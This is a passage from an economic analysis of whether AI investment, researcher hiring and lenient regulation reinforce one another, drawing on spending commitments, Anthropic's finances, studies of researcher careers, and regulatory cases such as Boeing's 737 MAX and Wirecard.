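Stanciuc reports in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (2026) that the five largest spenders have promised to pay more than $3 trillion. This includes $1.3 trillion for leases that have not yet begun, some of which run for 30 years. Alphabet alone has committed over $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier. The total is only a rough guide, because each company counts its commitments differently and some of the money is not for data centres.

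Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in commitments in the November 2026 update to the filing for its initial public offering. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. At that rate, paying for these commitments would take about 13 years, even if Anthropic had no other costs. The total excludes another $150–175 billion in estimated payments for computing power, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

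There is a sensible reason for such promises. Anthropic had to buy some of its computing power at short notice, and it told investors that this "currently costs significantly more" than power bought under multi-year contracts. The long contracts will save it a lot of money if its revenue grows quickly, but if growth stops, it will have to keep paying for computers it doesn't need or persuade its suppliers to release it from the contracts.

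Some commitments are less binding than others. According to InterCapital, either side can end one of Anthropic's contracts, worth up to $45 billion, with 90 days' notice. Some data centre leases also contain exit clauses. But when a tenant leaves, the owner is left with an empty building and perhaps a loan to repay, so the cost of reversal often moves to another company.

Spending commitments lock companies in financially, which makes spending a less reliable guide to what their managers believe. If managers lost confidence in AI tomorrow, they would still pay for much of what they had already ordered, so part of the spending in 2028 will reflect what they believed in 2026. Investors who took that spending as proof of continuing confidence could be badly wrong, and might put in more money themselves as a result.

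This lock-in would weaken with time, because the equipment wears out. About 65% of Alphabet's recent infrastructure spending went on servers and networking equipment with a useful life of about six years. Even a company that honoured every contract would eventually have to decide whether to replace the equipment.

### Start-ups funded in hot markets

Earlier investment cycles offer a better test of whether money changes innovation or only follows it. *Investment cycles and startup innovation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2013) studied start-ups backed by venture capital funds, which buy stakes in young companies. It compared start-ups that received their first investment in "hot" markets, when venture capital was plentiful, with those first funded at other times.

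The hot-market start-ups were more likely to go bankrupt. But those that went public were worth more on their first day of trading, had more patents, and had patents that later inventors cited more often.

These results fit the explanation that plentiful money lets investors take bigger risks. Carelessness alone would lead to more failures but would not obviously make the survivors more innovative, and better ideas alone would not explain the extra bankruptcies. As Rhodes-Kropf told MIT Sloan, "everything that would have been funded before gets funded", and more radical projects get money as well. The pattern was strongest among the most experienced investors, which also counts against the idea that booms just attract foolish investors.

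Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf conclude that the additional money partly caused the innovation by making it cheaper to try new ideas. Queen's School of Business' *Startup Investment* summarizes the lesson as "money can change innovation and innovation outcomes". This supports the part of the AI loop in which investment leads to progress.

However, the comparison of patents covers only companies that went public. A riskier group of start-ups will tend to have more impressive survivors even if the group as a whole achieves no more, so the result does not show that booms increase innovation per dollar. The study also does not examine whether the new inventions attracted further investment, which a complete loop would require.

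There is another reason to be cautious about applying the result to AI. Venture capitalists in a hot market spread their money over many small experiments. AI takes in 87% of venture funding, according to Lichtenberg, but *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) reports that a few firms account for much of the value of private AI companies. Several of the largest labs are also building similar systems. Extra money may therefore speed up progress along one path more than it produces new ideas.

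### Slower growth and selective investors

If the loop gain is above 1, each round of growth should be larger than the last. Anthropic's revenue instead grew less in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, rising by about $5.4 billion (47%) after an increase of roughly $6.8 billion (144%).

Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts, which may reflect competition from other labs, reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Costs also rose, and the company went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million, mainly because of expensive short-term computing power. Lower prices and more expensive computing power are both balancing effects.

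The boom isn't necessarily ending. Growth of 47% a quarter would still multiply revenue almost fivefold in a year, and the loss included $2 billion in charges for matching employees' donations. One quarter is also too short a period for estimating a loop's gain, especially since a shortage of computing power may have held back sales. But the figures show that growth can slow while money is plentiful.

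Shareholders have not been rewarding every company that spends on AI, either. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, describes how they reacted to three sets of results at the end of October:

| Company | Cloud business | Reaction of its share price |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Revenue more than doubled | Fell almost 13% |
| Amazon | Demand remained high | Fell about 7% |
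| Microsoft | Azure revenue grew 48% | Rose about 4% |

Alphabet had its worst day ever on the stock market, losing $500 billion in value. Its total revenue and profits were lower than analysts had expected, and investors worried that AI might take users away from its search engine. Amazon also missed expectations, while Microsoft beat them. If investors were simply acting on a self-fulfilling belief, they would probably have given these differences less attention.

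It is too early to know whether falling share prices will restrain spending. Alphabet and Amazon announced their plans with their results, before shareholders could react, and both expected to invest considerably more in 2027. If they keep to those plans despite lower share prices, investors' expectations affect investment less than they seem to, at least at companies with large profits from other businesses.

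Three weeks later, investors were much more enthusiastic about Anthropic. It sold shares at $83 each, above its proposed range, valuing the company at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). That was about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. The shares opened 34% above the IPO price (Euronews, *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut*, 2026). Buyers already knew from the filing that growth had slowed and that the company had made a loss.

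Investors may have been carried away, or they may have judged that such rapid growth was worth the price. We can't tell which from share prices alone. Wang and Chen define a bubble as the part of a price above the value of expected future profits, but a large gap might only mean that the estimate of those profits was too low. Wang and Chen conclude that AI is a real technological revolution with bubbles in some areas, such as application companies with thin profits and speculative data centre projects.

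### How much revenue explains

The simplest reply to the loop theory is that people are paying for AI. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from $1.4 billion to $17 billion in a year, and Microsoft's chief financial officer said in October that demand still exceeded supply. A company in that position has a good reason to build data centres, whatever other investors believe. Anthropic's valuation rose about sixteenfold between March 2025 and June 2026, which seems less extraordinary beside a twelvefold increase in annual sales.

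This reply convincingly explains why companies are investing more, but some of the revenue is weaker evidence than it appears. Wang and Chen cite the $75 billion that Nvidia earned from data centres in one quarter as a sign that the boom is sound. But Nvidia's sales are largely other companies' capital expenditure, so they show that AI companies want chips, but not that those companies will earn the money back. Cloud revenue has a similar problem when the customer is a lab spending its investors' money. The best evidence is what businesses and individuals pay to use AI, though even some of those businesses may be start-ups funded by venture capital.

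Current revenue is also small compared with what the equipment has to earn. In Wachter and Wachter's model, the five companies end up with about $1.7 trillion of capital. Investors require a return of 15% a year, and replacing worn-out equipment takes another 25%, so the capital has to bring in about $670 billion a year after other running costs. Anthropic's annualized revenue was $68 billion in the third quarter. Other companies earn money from AI too, and the hyperscalers use some of their equipment for other purposes, but most of the return is still forecast rather than earned.

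Someone who has watched sales grow twelvefold can reasonably expect more growth without being influenced by other investors, and that forecast need not be self-fulfilling. Real demand probably accounts for much of the boom, and easy finance has probably made it larger and faster. The accounts don't show how much larger, because AI improved, sales grew and money became more plentiful over the same years.

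A rise in interest rates would affect investors first, so it could help to separate these effects. Such a rise is quite possible. Oil prices rose sharply after the Strait of Hormuz closed in early 2026, and the BIS warned that central banks might have to raise rates if inflation persisted. If rates rose and companies built fewer data centres, but AI kept improving and attracting customers at the same pace, the self-reinforcing loop would look weak.

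## What employment records show about researchers

Employment records clearly show that large numbers of AI researchers have moved from universities to far better-paying companies over the past two decades. The records provide much less evidence about whether these moves speed up AI's progress, and almost none about whether the moves influence investors or governments, which they would have to do for talent to be part of a self-reinforcing loop.

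### From universities to companies

The most detailed figures come from *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, a University of Chicago working paper by Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026). They matched scientific papers to confidential US Census Bureau job records and followed 42,000 AI researchers from 2001 to 2021. Studies that track researchers through their papers tend to lose people who join a company and stop publishing, but the Census records show where people worked and what they earned whether or not they published.

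| | 2001 | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI researchers working in industry | 48% | 68% (2019) |
| Annual pay of the top 1% in industry | $595,000 | $1.94 million (2021) |
| Annual pay of the top 1% in universities | $301,000 | $392,000 (2021) |

All the pay figures are in 2015 dollars. The gap between the two top groups grew about fivefold, to $1.5 million a year, and the true gap is probably larger because the records leave out unexercised stock options.

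Most researchers in industry earn far less than this. Their number rose from about 7,500 in the first decade to 18,000 in the second, while their average pay rose by about 30%. Companies could therefore hire many more researchers without paying all of them star salaries.

Each year in the early 2020s, about 3.4% of the AI researchers at universities left for industry, up from 2.2% in the early 2010s. After 2017, researchers under 40 moved more often to companies that had at least 1,000 employees and were at least 20 years old, while their moves to other companies stayed level. Part of that shift may have occurred because Google turned 20 in 2018 and so met the age threshold.

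Pay for the highest earners rose sharply after 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Researchers' shift to large companies followed the 2017 publication of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. This timing fits a simple explanation, that breakthroughs made research more valuable and companies bid for the people who could do it. Self-fulfilling expectations may have added to the bidding, but the records can be explained without them. The data end in 2021, before ChatGPT and the surge in AI spending.

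### Accepted and rejected authors

Trends like these don't show whether companies or researchers drove the moves. Companies may have sought out AI researchers, or people who already wanted a job at Google may have taken up AI to get one. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, found a way to distinguish between these explanations.

The study used the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading AI conference that publishes every submission, including rejected ones, with the referees' scores. Referees score papers from 1 to 10, and 6 means a marginal acceptance. ICLR accepts most papers that average above 6.5 and rejects most below 5. For papers in between, the decision depends heavily on which editor handles them. In 2014, another large AI conference sent some papers to a second set of reviewers, who rejected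 60% of those the first set had accepted.

Miserocchi and colleagues followed about 18,000 people who submitted to ICLR for the first time between 2017 and 2020. To make accepted and rejected authors comparable, they estimated each author's chance of acceptance from the paper's scores and the author's age, education, publications and earlier jobs. Rejected authors count for more if they closely resemble accepted ones. A rejected author with an 80% estimated chance of acceptance gets a weight of 4 (0.8 / 0.2), and one with a 20% chance gets a weight of 0.25. After this adjustment, accepted and rejected authors had been equally likely to work for a top technology company in the three years before the conference.

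Having a paper accepted raised an author's chance of moving to one of six large technology companies by about 3 percentage points after one year and by 4.5–6.7 points after two to three years. For students and postdoctoral researchers, the increase reached 9.4 points in the third year. Among these early-career authors, the lasting increase was among men, while women became more likely to get a tenure-track university job.

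This comparison is much better evidence of causation than a trend would be. The two groups had similar careers and papers, and presumably a similar wish to work in industry, so their preferences can't easily explain a difference that appears only after the decision. Accepted authors were also no more likely than rejected ones to list a full-time job online, which suggests that they hadn't just updated their profiles more diligently. The match isn't perfect, because accepted papers still scored 0.38 points higher on average, and editors may have noticed qualities that the scores didn't reflect.

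The experiment shows that large companies want AI researchers and use publications to find them. It doesn't show how much the companies' money matters, since Miserocchi and colleagues had no data on pay and every company in the study was already rich. A direct test of whether money attracts talent would compare similar companies after one unexpectedly received more funding.

### Fewer papers and fewer teachers

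Researchers publish much less once they join a company. Akcigit and colleagues compared people who left universities for industry with people of the same age and field who moved between universities. The comparison suggests that, three years after the move, those in industry were writing 64% fewer papers, filing 530% more patents and earning 63% more than if they had stayed in universities. The rise in patents is from a low base, and the chance of patenting anything in a given year went up by only 6 percentage points.

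Miserocchi and colleagues found a similar fall and estimate that the public loses about 1,050 AI papers a year because researchers chose top companies over universities. They warn that the estimate could be too high if researchers try to attract recruiters by publishing unusually often just before they move.

The effect on the quality of researchers' work is less clear. *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* finds that their work tends to become less novel and less influential after they move to industry, whereas Miserocchi and colleagues find that people who join top companies become more likely to produce highly cited AI papers. Papers are also a poor measure of progress at a company that keeps its best ideas secret. Fewer publications could mean faster progress inside a few companies and slower progress everywhere else.

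When companies hire professors, they also leave fewer people to train the next generation. The computer scientist Ed Lazowska called this a tragedy of the commons, according to Axios' *A feud atop AI's commanding heights* (2018). Each company gains from hiring a professor, but all of them later have fewer graduates to choose from. The Chinese financial journalist 张, in *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*, describes a new wave of departures in 2026 from universities including Stanford and the University of Virginia. Joey Gonzalez, a professor at Berkeley, expects most colleagues who join AI labs on leave to stay there, because a university can't offer them comparable computing power.

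### Hiring between frontier labs

Frontier labs also recruit from one another. Mealha (2026) writes in *Million-dollar salaries, billion-dollar stakes* that perhaps only a few hundred people can build frontier systems at scale.

Meta made the most expensive attempt to hire AI researchers. In June 2025, after its Llama 4 model disappointed, it paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI and put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new unit called Meta Superintelligence Labs. Fortune (2026) reports that Meta offered researchers at rival labs packages, including shares, worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Sam Altman of OpenAI called the campaign "distasteful", according to eMarketer.

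Several of the recruits soon left, some for OpenAI (Axios, *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*, 2026). Andrew Tulloch, one of the best-paid employees in the industry, delayed leaving Meta until it had launched its Muse family of models in September 2026 (Albergotti, *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*, 2026). Luke Metz left OpenAI in 2024 for the start-up Thinking Machines, returned to OpenAI in early 2026 and joined Meta that August (Fried, *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*, 2026).

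Google has had similar trouble. It paid more than $2 billion in a deal that brought back Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, but lost him to OpenAI in June 2026, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026). John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work at Google DeepMind, left for Anthropic at about the same time. Fortune (2026) cites figures from the data company Zeki showing that in mid-2023 DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for every one who left, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. In 2025 the ratio was 3 at Meta, 5.7 at OpenAI and 22 at Anthropic.

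Of the people who left DeepMind in the year before Zeki's report, 60% went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. Such moves can change which lab is ahead, but they don't change the total number of researchers. When labs spend more to compete for researchers, much of the extra money therefore goes into higher pay. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose labs together increase their spending on researchers by 10%. If a 10% pay rise attracts 2.5% more people, pay goes up by about 8% and the number of researchers by only 2%. If it attracts 20% more people, the number of researchers goes up by nearly 7%. The first case is probably closer to the market for star researchers, and the second to the market for ordinary ones over a decade.

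Researchers are attracted by more than money. Fortune (2025) attributed Anthropic's success in hiring partly to its commitment to safety and the popularity of its models with programmers. If good models attract good researchers, a company's talent is partly a result of already being ahead.

Investors' expectations can also attract researchers directly, because a lab whose shares seem certain to rise can offer researchers shares instead of cash. By June 2026 people expected Anthropic and OpenAI to go public, and Fortune (2026) suggested that the potential wealth could have tempted even Shazeer and Jumper, who were already rich. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, reportedly worried that people were joining for the money rather than the mission.

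### Did buying talent buy a lead?

Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from its new unit, in April 2026, about ten months after the recruiting drive began. In Meta's own tests, it scored 42.8% on a set of difficult health questions, compared with 40.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and narrowly beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at searching the web, according to *Life After Llama*. But Meta admitted it was behind in coding and in long tasks that a model carries out on its own. An updated version in July still trailed the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI on a coding leaderboard, Fortune (2026) reported.

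Meta seems to have gotten a competitive model for its money, but not a lead. The spending may still have been worth it, since Meta might otherwise have fallen further behind. Nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the new researchers, because Meta was also spending heavily on computing power. One company's experience isn't conclusive, but it suggests that a lab's progress depends on more than the people it can hire away from other labs.

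Thinking Machines and other start-ups raised huge sums from investors and still lost staff to richer companies. Fortune (2026) explains that start-ups can't match the cash that Meta, Google and OpenAI offer, and that employees may consider start-up stock options riskier. Staff therefore tend to move to the labs that already have the most money, which strengthens the largest labs even if it adds nothing to the industry as a whole.

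### Careers that began in the dot-com boom

Hombert and Matray (2019), in *Technology Boom, Labor Reallocation, and Human Capital Depreciation*, used French employment records for 1994–2015 to study what happened to people who joined the technology boom of the late 1990s. The share of skilled newcomers to the labour market who began in information and communication technology (ICT) rose from 17% at the start of the boom to 31% at its peak, then fell back to 19% afterwards. Older workers hardly moved between industries.

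The newcomers started on 5% more than similar people in other industries, but fifteen years later they were earning 6% less. Over the whole period they earned about €18,000 less, after adjusting for when they were paid.

Perhaps the boom had attracted less able people, or perhaps the technology industry simply needed fewer workers afterwards. Hombert and Matray tested both ideas by looking at people who had joined the industry before and after the boom:

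| Started work in ICT | Starting pay compared with other industries | Pay in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| 1994–1996, before the boom | About the same or slightly higher | 6% lower |
| 1998–2001, during the boom | 5% higher | 6% lower |
| 2003–2005, after the boom | Slightly lower | About the same |

A fall in the quality of recruits can't explain the loss, because people who started before the boom had not chosen the industry because of it, yet they ended up just as far behind. Weak demand for ICT workers can't explain it either, because it would also have held back those who started after the boom, and they caught up. The remaining explanation is that skills learned during the boom went out of date quickly. This fits the finding that only workers in technical jobs suffered the loss, and that it was larger in companies with more technical staff.

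*Innovation Booms, Easy Financing, and Human Capital Accumulation* (Hombert and Matray, 2026), the latest version of the study, also finds that investors had put a disproportionate share of their money into the companies whose workers later lost the most productivity. Easy financing can attract many people and still leave them with skills that soon lose their value.

This is some of the best evidence that a boom draws in talent, and the fall back to 19% shows that the flow can reverse within a few years. But it doesn't prove that finance was the cause. Hombert and Matray point out that fast technological change could have both attracted the investment and made the skills obsolete. French graduates in the 1990s also far outnumbered the few hundred people who can build frontier AI, so their pay is a better guide to the prospects of today's computer science students than to those of someone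 like Shazeer.

### How a shortage becomes a glut

Students who respond to high salaries can eventually bring those salaries down. In *A Cobweb Model of the Supply and Starting Salary of New Engineers* (1976), the economist Richard Freeman explained why engineering tends to swing between shortage and surplus. Training an engineer takes about four years, so when demand jumps, as it did after the United States founded NASA in 1958, companies can only compete for existing engineers, and pay rises sharply. More students then choose engineering. They all graduate at about the same time, pay falls, and fewer students follow them.

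In this invented example, a market has 100,000 engineers earning $100,000 each when demand rises permanently. From then on, pay in thousands of dollars is 260 minus the number of engineers in thousands. Students look only at current pay, so the number of engineers four years later, in thousands, is 50 plus half of current pay in thousands of dollars.

| Years after the rise in demand | Engineers | Pay |
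|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | $160,000 |
| 4 | 130,000 | $130,000 |
| 8 | 115,000 | $145,000 |
| 12 | 122,500 | $137,500 |
| Long run | 120,000 | $140,000 |

Pay starts $20,000 above its long-run level, then falls to $10,000 below it, then rises to $5,000 above it. Each deviation is half as large as the last and in the opposite direction, which makes this a balancing loop with a gain of −0.5. If students responded more than twice as strongly to pay, the swings would grow instead of shrinking. The path looks like a cobweb on a graph of supply and demand.

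The pattern fits engineering quite well. Syverson applied Freeman's model to American data up to 1986 and found that it followed the ups and downs in enrolment, and that starting salaries and research spending were among the important causes. Other economists doubt that students are so short-sighted. In Jaewoo Ryoo and Sherwin Rosen's model, described in the National Academies' *Forecasting Demand and Supply of Doctoral Scientists and Engineers* (2000), students choose engineering based on the demand they expect in future. Gluts should be smaller if students forecast well, but students who all believe the same exaggerated forecast about AI could easily produce a larger one.

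A doctorate takes longer than an engineering degree, so someone who chose AI research because of Meta's offers in 2025 may not finish before the early 2030s. A glut of researchers would lower their pay but wouldn't necessarily slow AI down, because labs could hire more people for the same money. The balancing effect is strongest during the shortage, when labs have money but can't find enough people to hire.

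### What could weaken the link

Some researchers leave a lab because they think it is moving too fast. Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024, saying it put "shiny products" ahead of safety, and joined Anthropic, which also builds frontier models. A move like this may improve safety at the new lab but do little to slow AI development.

Researchers may have more influence if they act together and stay in their jobs. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that elite researchers were leading a rebellion inside the frontier companies. A few hundred people who are almost impossible to replace could put real pressure on their employers, although each would lose a lot of money if the protest reduced the company's value.

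Companies can end the relationship too. Meta hired a team of safety specialists from the start-up Virtue AI in late June 2026 and let them go about three months later, according to 전 (2026), *메타, AI 안전 전문가들 영입 3개월 만에 해고*. In Gold (2026), *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI*, a spokesman blamed a clash of working styles and said that Meta was still working on safety.

Immigration limits could have a larger effect. The figures in Akcigit and colleagues' study imply that people born outside the United States accounted for about three-fifths of the growth in the number of AI researchers in American industry between the two decades. Visas also help companies avoid the worst of the cobweb cycle. The National Academy of Engineering's *Understanding the Educational and Career Pathways of Engineers* (2018) explains that employers can recruit a foreign engineer within about a year instead of waiting four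 years for new graduates. Tighter limits would therefore make shortages last longer and push pay higher. They might also send researchers to labs in China and other countries, strengthening the rivals that American politicians worry about.

AI systems that do research themselves would weaken the link in a different way. A lab that could buy more computing power and have its models run the experiments would no longer have to wait for universities to train more people. Turning money into progress would depend less on talent, but the loop as a whole could become stronger, because chips are easier to add than experts. The most sought-after researchers would be less able to slow a lab down by leaving.

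### From talent back to investors and governments

For talent to be part of a loop, hiring also has to influence the people who supply the money and write the rules. There are a few hints that investors care about who works where. They funded Thinking Machines and similar start-ups largely on the founders' reputations. Google's shares fell on the Monday after Shazeer and Jumper announced they were leaving, according to *The AI talent wars are heating up again* (2026).

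A one-day fall in a share price could have many causes. Economists could collect all the announced moves of well-known researchers and check whether share prices changed more on those days than the rest of the market. Even a clear effect might only mean that investors expected OpenAI or Anthropic to take customers from Google. A move would strengthen the loop only if it increased investment in AI as a whole, and no study of these careers has measured that.

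The evidence on governments is weaker still. Neither the Census records nor the ICLR data contain information about regulation. A minister might plausibly hesitate to pass a law that could drive the country's best researchers abroad, and companies have a strong incentive to encourage that fear. Showing that this fear affects regulation would require cases in which officials dropped or softened a rule only because they expected to lose researchers.

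## When governments go easy on their own companies

A government that leaves an AI company alone may be trying to help it beat foreign rivals. But its officials may also dislike regulation in general, lobbyists may have persuaded them, or they may understand the technology too poorly to write a good rule. Only the wish to help against foreign rivals counts as regulatory deference, the link in the loop between AI's progress and lenient rules. Each motive should leave different traces:

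| Reason for leniency | Who benefits | What should end it |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | Domestic companies, while foreign competitors face the normal rules | The foreign threat fades |
| Ideology | All companies, even in industries without foreign rivals | A government with other views takes office |
| Lobbying | Companies with influence, wherever they are based | Those companies lose their access to officials |
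| Lack of expertise | Any company whose work is hard to check | The regulator hires more specialists |

In practice these reasons overlap, because a lobbyist's best argument is often that a rule would help a foreign competitor. An official who talks about China may be sincere or may want a respectable excuse. How a regulator treats a foreign company in the same position is therefore better evidence than the reasons its officials give.

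Some of the best-documented cases come from outside AI, where investigations into disasters uncovered what regulators and companies knew at the time.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

In the early 2010s, Europe's Airbus was selling a new fuel-efficient plane, the A320neo, and Boeing needed a competitor quickly. It updated the 737, a 1960s design, and called the result the 737 MAX. Two of the new planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor caused software called MCAS to push the plane's nose down repeatedly.

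The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, had certified the plane as safe. For more than 50 years it has relied on manufacturers' employees for part of this work, and about 1,500 people at Boeing had authority to act on its behalf. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's 2020 report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, the FAA at first delegated 28 of the plane's 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it approved the plane, it had delegated 79 of 91.

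Some of these employees, who were supposed to represent the FAA, knew about problems and did not tell the agency. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. At least four of the employees knew about the test, but no rule required them to report it. In 2013 another agreed to a plan to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might have meant more certification work and pilot training.

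The FAA's managers were also lenient. They overruled the agency's technical experts on the rudder cables of Boeing's 737 MAX and the lightning protection of its 787. They also let Boeing leave out a modern system for alerting pilots to faults, after the company argued that installing one would be impractical and expensive. In 2015 the FAA settled 13 enforcement investigations for an initial payment of $12 million. Boeing made more than $80 billion in gross profits during the period when most of the violations occurred.

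All this is strong evidence that the FAA was lenient with Boeing, but much weaker evidence that it was lenient because Airbus was foreign. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blames "regulatory capture", in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it supervises, and that can happen without a foreign competitor. Competition with Airbus clearly put pressure on Boeing's managers, but the committee's report quotes no FAA official who approved something to help an American company beat a European one.

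A lack of resources is another reason the FAA delegates work to manufacturers. In an FAA survey that only a quarter of safety staff answered, 52% of respondents said the agency had too few people and resources for safety. Regulators in other countries also delegate work to manufacturers as planes become more complex. But FAA managers overruled the experts they did have, and a shortage of experts can't explain that.

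A comparison with the FAA's treatment of Airbus would help show whether the agency favored Boeing as an American company, but the investigation covered only Boeing. China, the European Union and Canada all grounded the 737 MAX before the United States did, which hints at favoritism. But the FAA grounded it only three days after the second crash, and may have wanted more evidence first. Democratic staff wrote the report, and Republicans on the committee called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*.

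### Wirecard and the ban on short selling

There is clearer evidence that Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, was concerned for a domestic company, the payments firm Wirecard. Wirecard, based near Munich, was for a time worth more than Deutsche Bank. It collapsed in June 2020 after its auditor announced that €1.9 billion, about a quarter of its balance sheet, was missing. Britain's *Financial Times* had been questioning its accounts since 2015.

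In early 2019 the newspaper reported that Wirecard staff in Singapore had falsified accounts, and the share price fell from €167 to €99 in just over two weeks. Some investors were *short selling*, which means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back more cheaply. On 18 February BaFin banned new short positions in Wirecard for two months. BaFin's *General Administrative Act of the Federal Financial Supervisory Authority* (2019) justified the ban partly by "this company's importance for the economy" and noted that short sellers held their positions "in particular from abroad".

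Two months later BaFin filed a criminal complaint against two *Financial Times* journalists and several short sellers. Police in Singapore had already raided Wirecard's offices, so BaFin had good reason to think the reporting was accurate.

In *The Wirecard scandal and the role of BaFin*, Jakubeit (2021) argues that the best explanation is "home-country bias". European countries share most of their financial rules but enforce them separately, which gives each regulator a reason to protect its own country's companies from competitors. BaFin also reports to the finance ministry, and a 2007 study scored its independence at 47%, compared with an average of 68% for national regulators. In an earlier memo to the ministry about suspicious trading in Wirecard shares, BaFin had remarked that the suspects were mainly Israeli and British.

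BaFin's weak powers are a good explanation for its failure to find the fraud at Wirecard, but they do not explain why it used the powers it did have against the company's critics. A private panel with 15 employees and a budget of €6 million a year had to examine company accounts first, and it reportedly put one person on the case. The accounting firm KPMG later used about 40 people and spent around €10 million on its audit of Wirecard.

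BaFin's ban also has an innocent explanation. Munich prosecutors had passed on Wirecard's claim that journalists were blackmailing it, and had recently concluded that a 2016 attack on the company's shares involved market manipulation. Someone who believed both could have seen the ban as ordinary protection of investors. But Germany's central bank told BaFin beforehand that it saw no wider danger to the market and did not support the ban.

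BaFin's *Wirecard AG* (2019) notes that the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) approved the ban. ESMA had no obvious reason to favour a German company, but it may have relied heavily on BaFin's account of the facts. After Wirecard collapsed, ESMA (2020) criticised BaFin's independence from companies and the government, partly because BaFin lacked information about its own employees' shareholdings. Some BaFin staff had traded Wirecard shares during the investigation, but Jakubeit considers this too little to show that Wirecard had captured the regulator. He also warns that home-country bias describes incentives and does not prove that anyone at BaFin consciously tried to protect a national champion.

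Even so, Wirecard is a better example of deference than Boeing, because BaFin cited the company's national importance and the foreign origin of its critics. It also shows how leniency can support investors' confidence. Wirecard's shares rose 11% after the ban, according to City A.M.'s *German regulator bans short selling on fintech firm Wirecard after shares plunge*. The ban probably caused part of that rise by removing potential sellers. But many shareholders also took BaFin's actions as a sign that the allegations were false, and those who kept their shares for that reason lost most of their money the following year.

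### American leniency towards AI

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of large technology companies, argued in 2025 that American AI firms had spent years invoking competition with China to ward off regulation. They or their allies cited the supposed arms race when opposing a federal data protection law, a package of antitrust reforms in 2022 and a broad bill on AI accountability.

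None of these bills became law, but the arms-race argument may not have been decisive. Congress had failed to pass a general privacy law long before most politicians were thinking about AI, partly because the parties disagreed over whether it should override state laws and let individuals sue. Companies' repeated use of the argument is good evidence that they expect it to work, but to show that it did, we would need to find legislators who stopped supporting a bill after hearing it.

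The argument later also helped companies get active support. The Biden administration planned to make room for new AI infrastructure, with conditions such as security measures, while keeping advanced chips from China. OpenAI suggested that it might move abroad if it did not get enough help, and told the government that letting AI companies train on copyrighted work was a matter of national security. The AI Now Institute notes that several people from the technology industry then took senior posts under President Trump, which made lobbying and deference even harder to tell apart.

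The Trump administration made its main decisions in favour of AI companies in 2025:

| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| 20 January | Trump repeals Biden's order on AI safety |
| 23 January | A new order makes it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" |
| 23 July | An action plan, *Winning the Race*, tells agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding some federal money |
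| 11 December | An order creates a task force to challenge state AI laws in court |

The action plan's title refers to rivalry, and the December order was also justified as part of a race with adversaries. Judged by official language alone, this is the clearest case of deference in this section. But in January 2025 Trump also ordered agencies to eliminate ten existing regulations for every new one, in industries with and without foreign competitors. His administration would probably have opposed many AI rules even if China had no AI companies.

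The campaign against state AI laws is also not a very good example of a government deferring to its own companies. A state law on AI usually applies to any company that does business there, so striking it down helps Chinese and French companies as well as American ones. American companies benefit much more because they have most of the customers, but that doesn't show that their nationality was the reason for the policy.

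In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it. If fear of China had made leniency inevitable, at least a few dozen senators should have voted to keep the ban. The administration then tried to achieve part of the same goal through executive orders, which bind federal agencies but can't repeal state laws.

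### Europe's delays

In the European Union, many of the companies that gain from leniency are American. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act left out general-purpose AI, which can do many different tasks. The New Atlantis' *How the State Built This AI Moment* (2023) attributes the omission partly to lobbying by large technology companies. At least 26 of the 52 members of the EU's expert group on AI had ties to such companies, including Google, Meta and Microsoft.

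Lobbying therefore explains that part of the draft better than deference does. The companies' success did not last, because legislators later added duties for the makers of general-purpose models, and those duties began to apply in August 2025.

The Commission has since tried to loosen the rules in other ways. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw a proposed law to make it easier to claim compensation for harm caused by AI. That July, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI lab Mistral, called for a two-year pause in parts of the AI Act. In November the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as machinery, the date would move from August 2027 to as late as August 2028.

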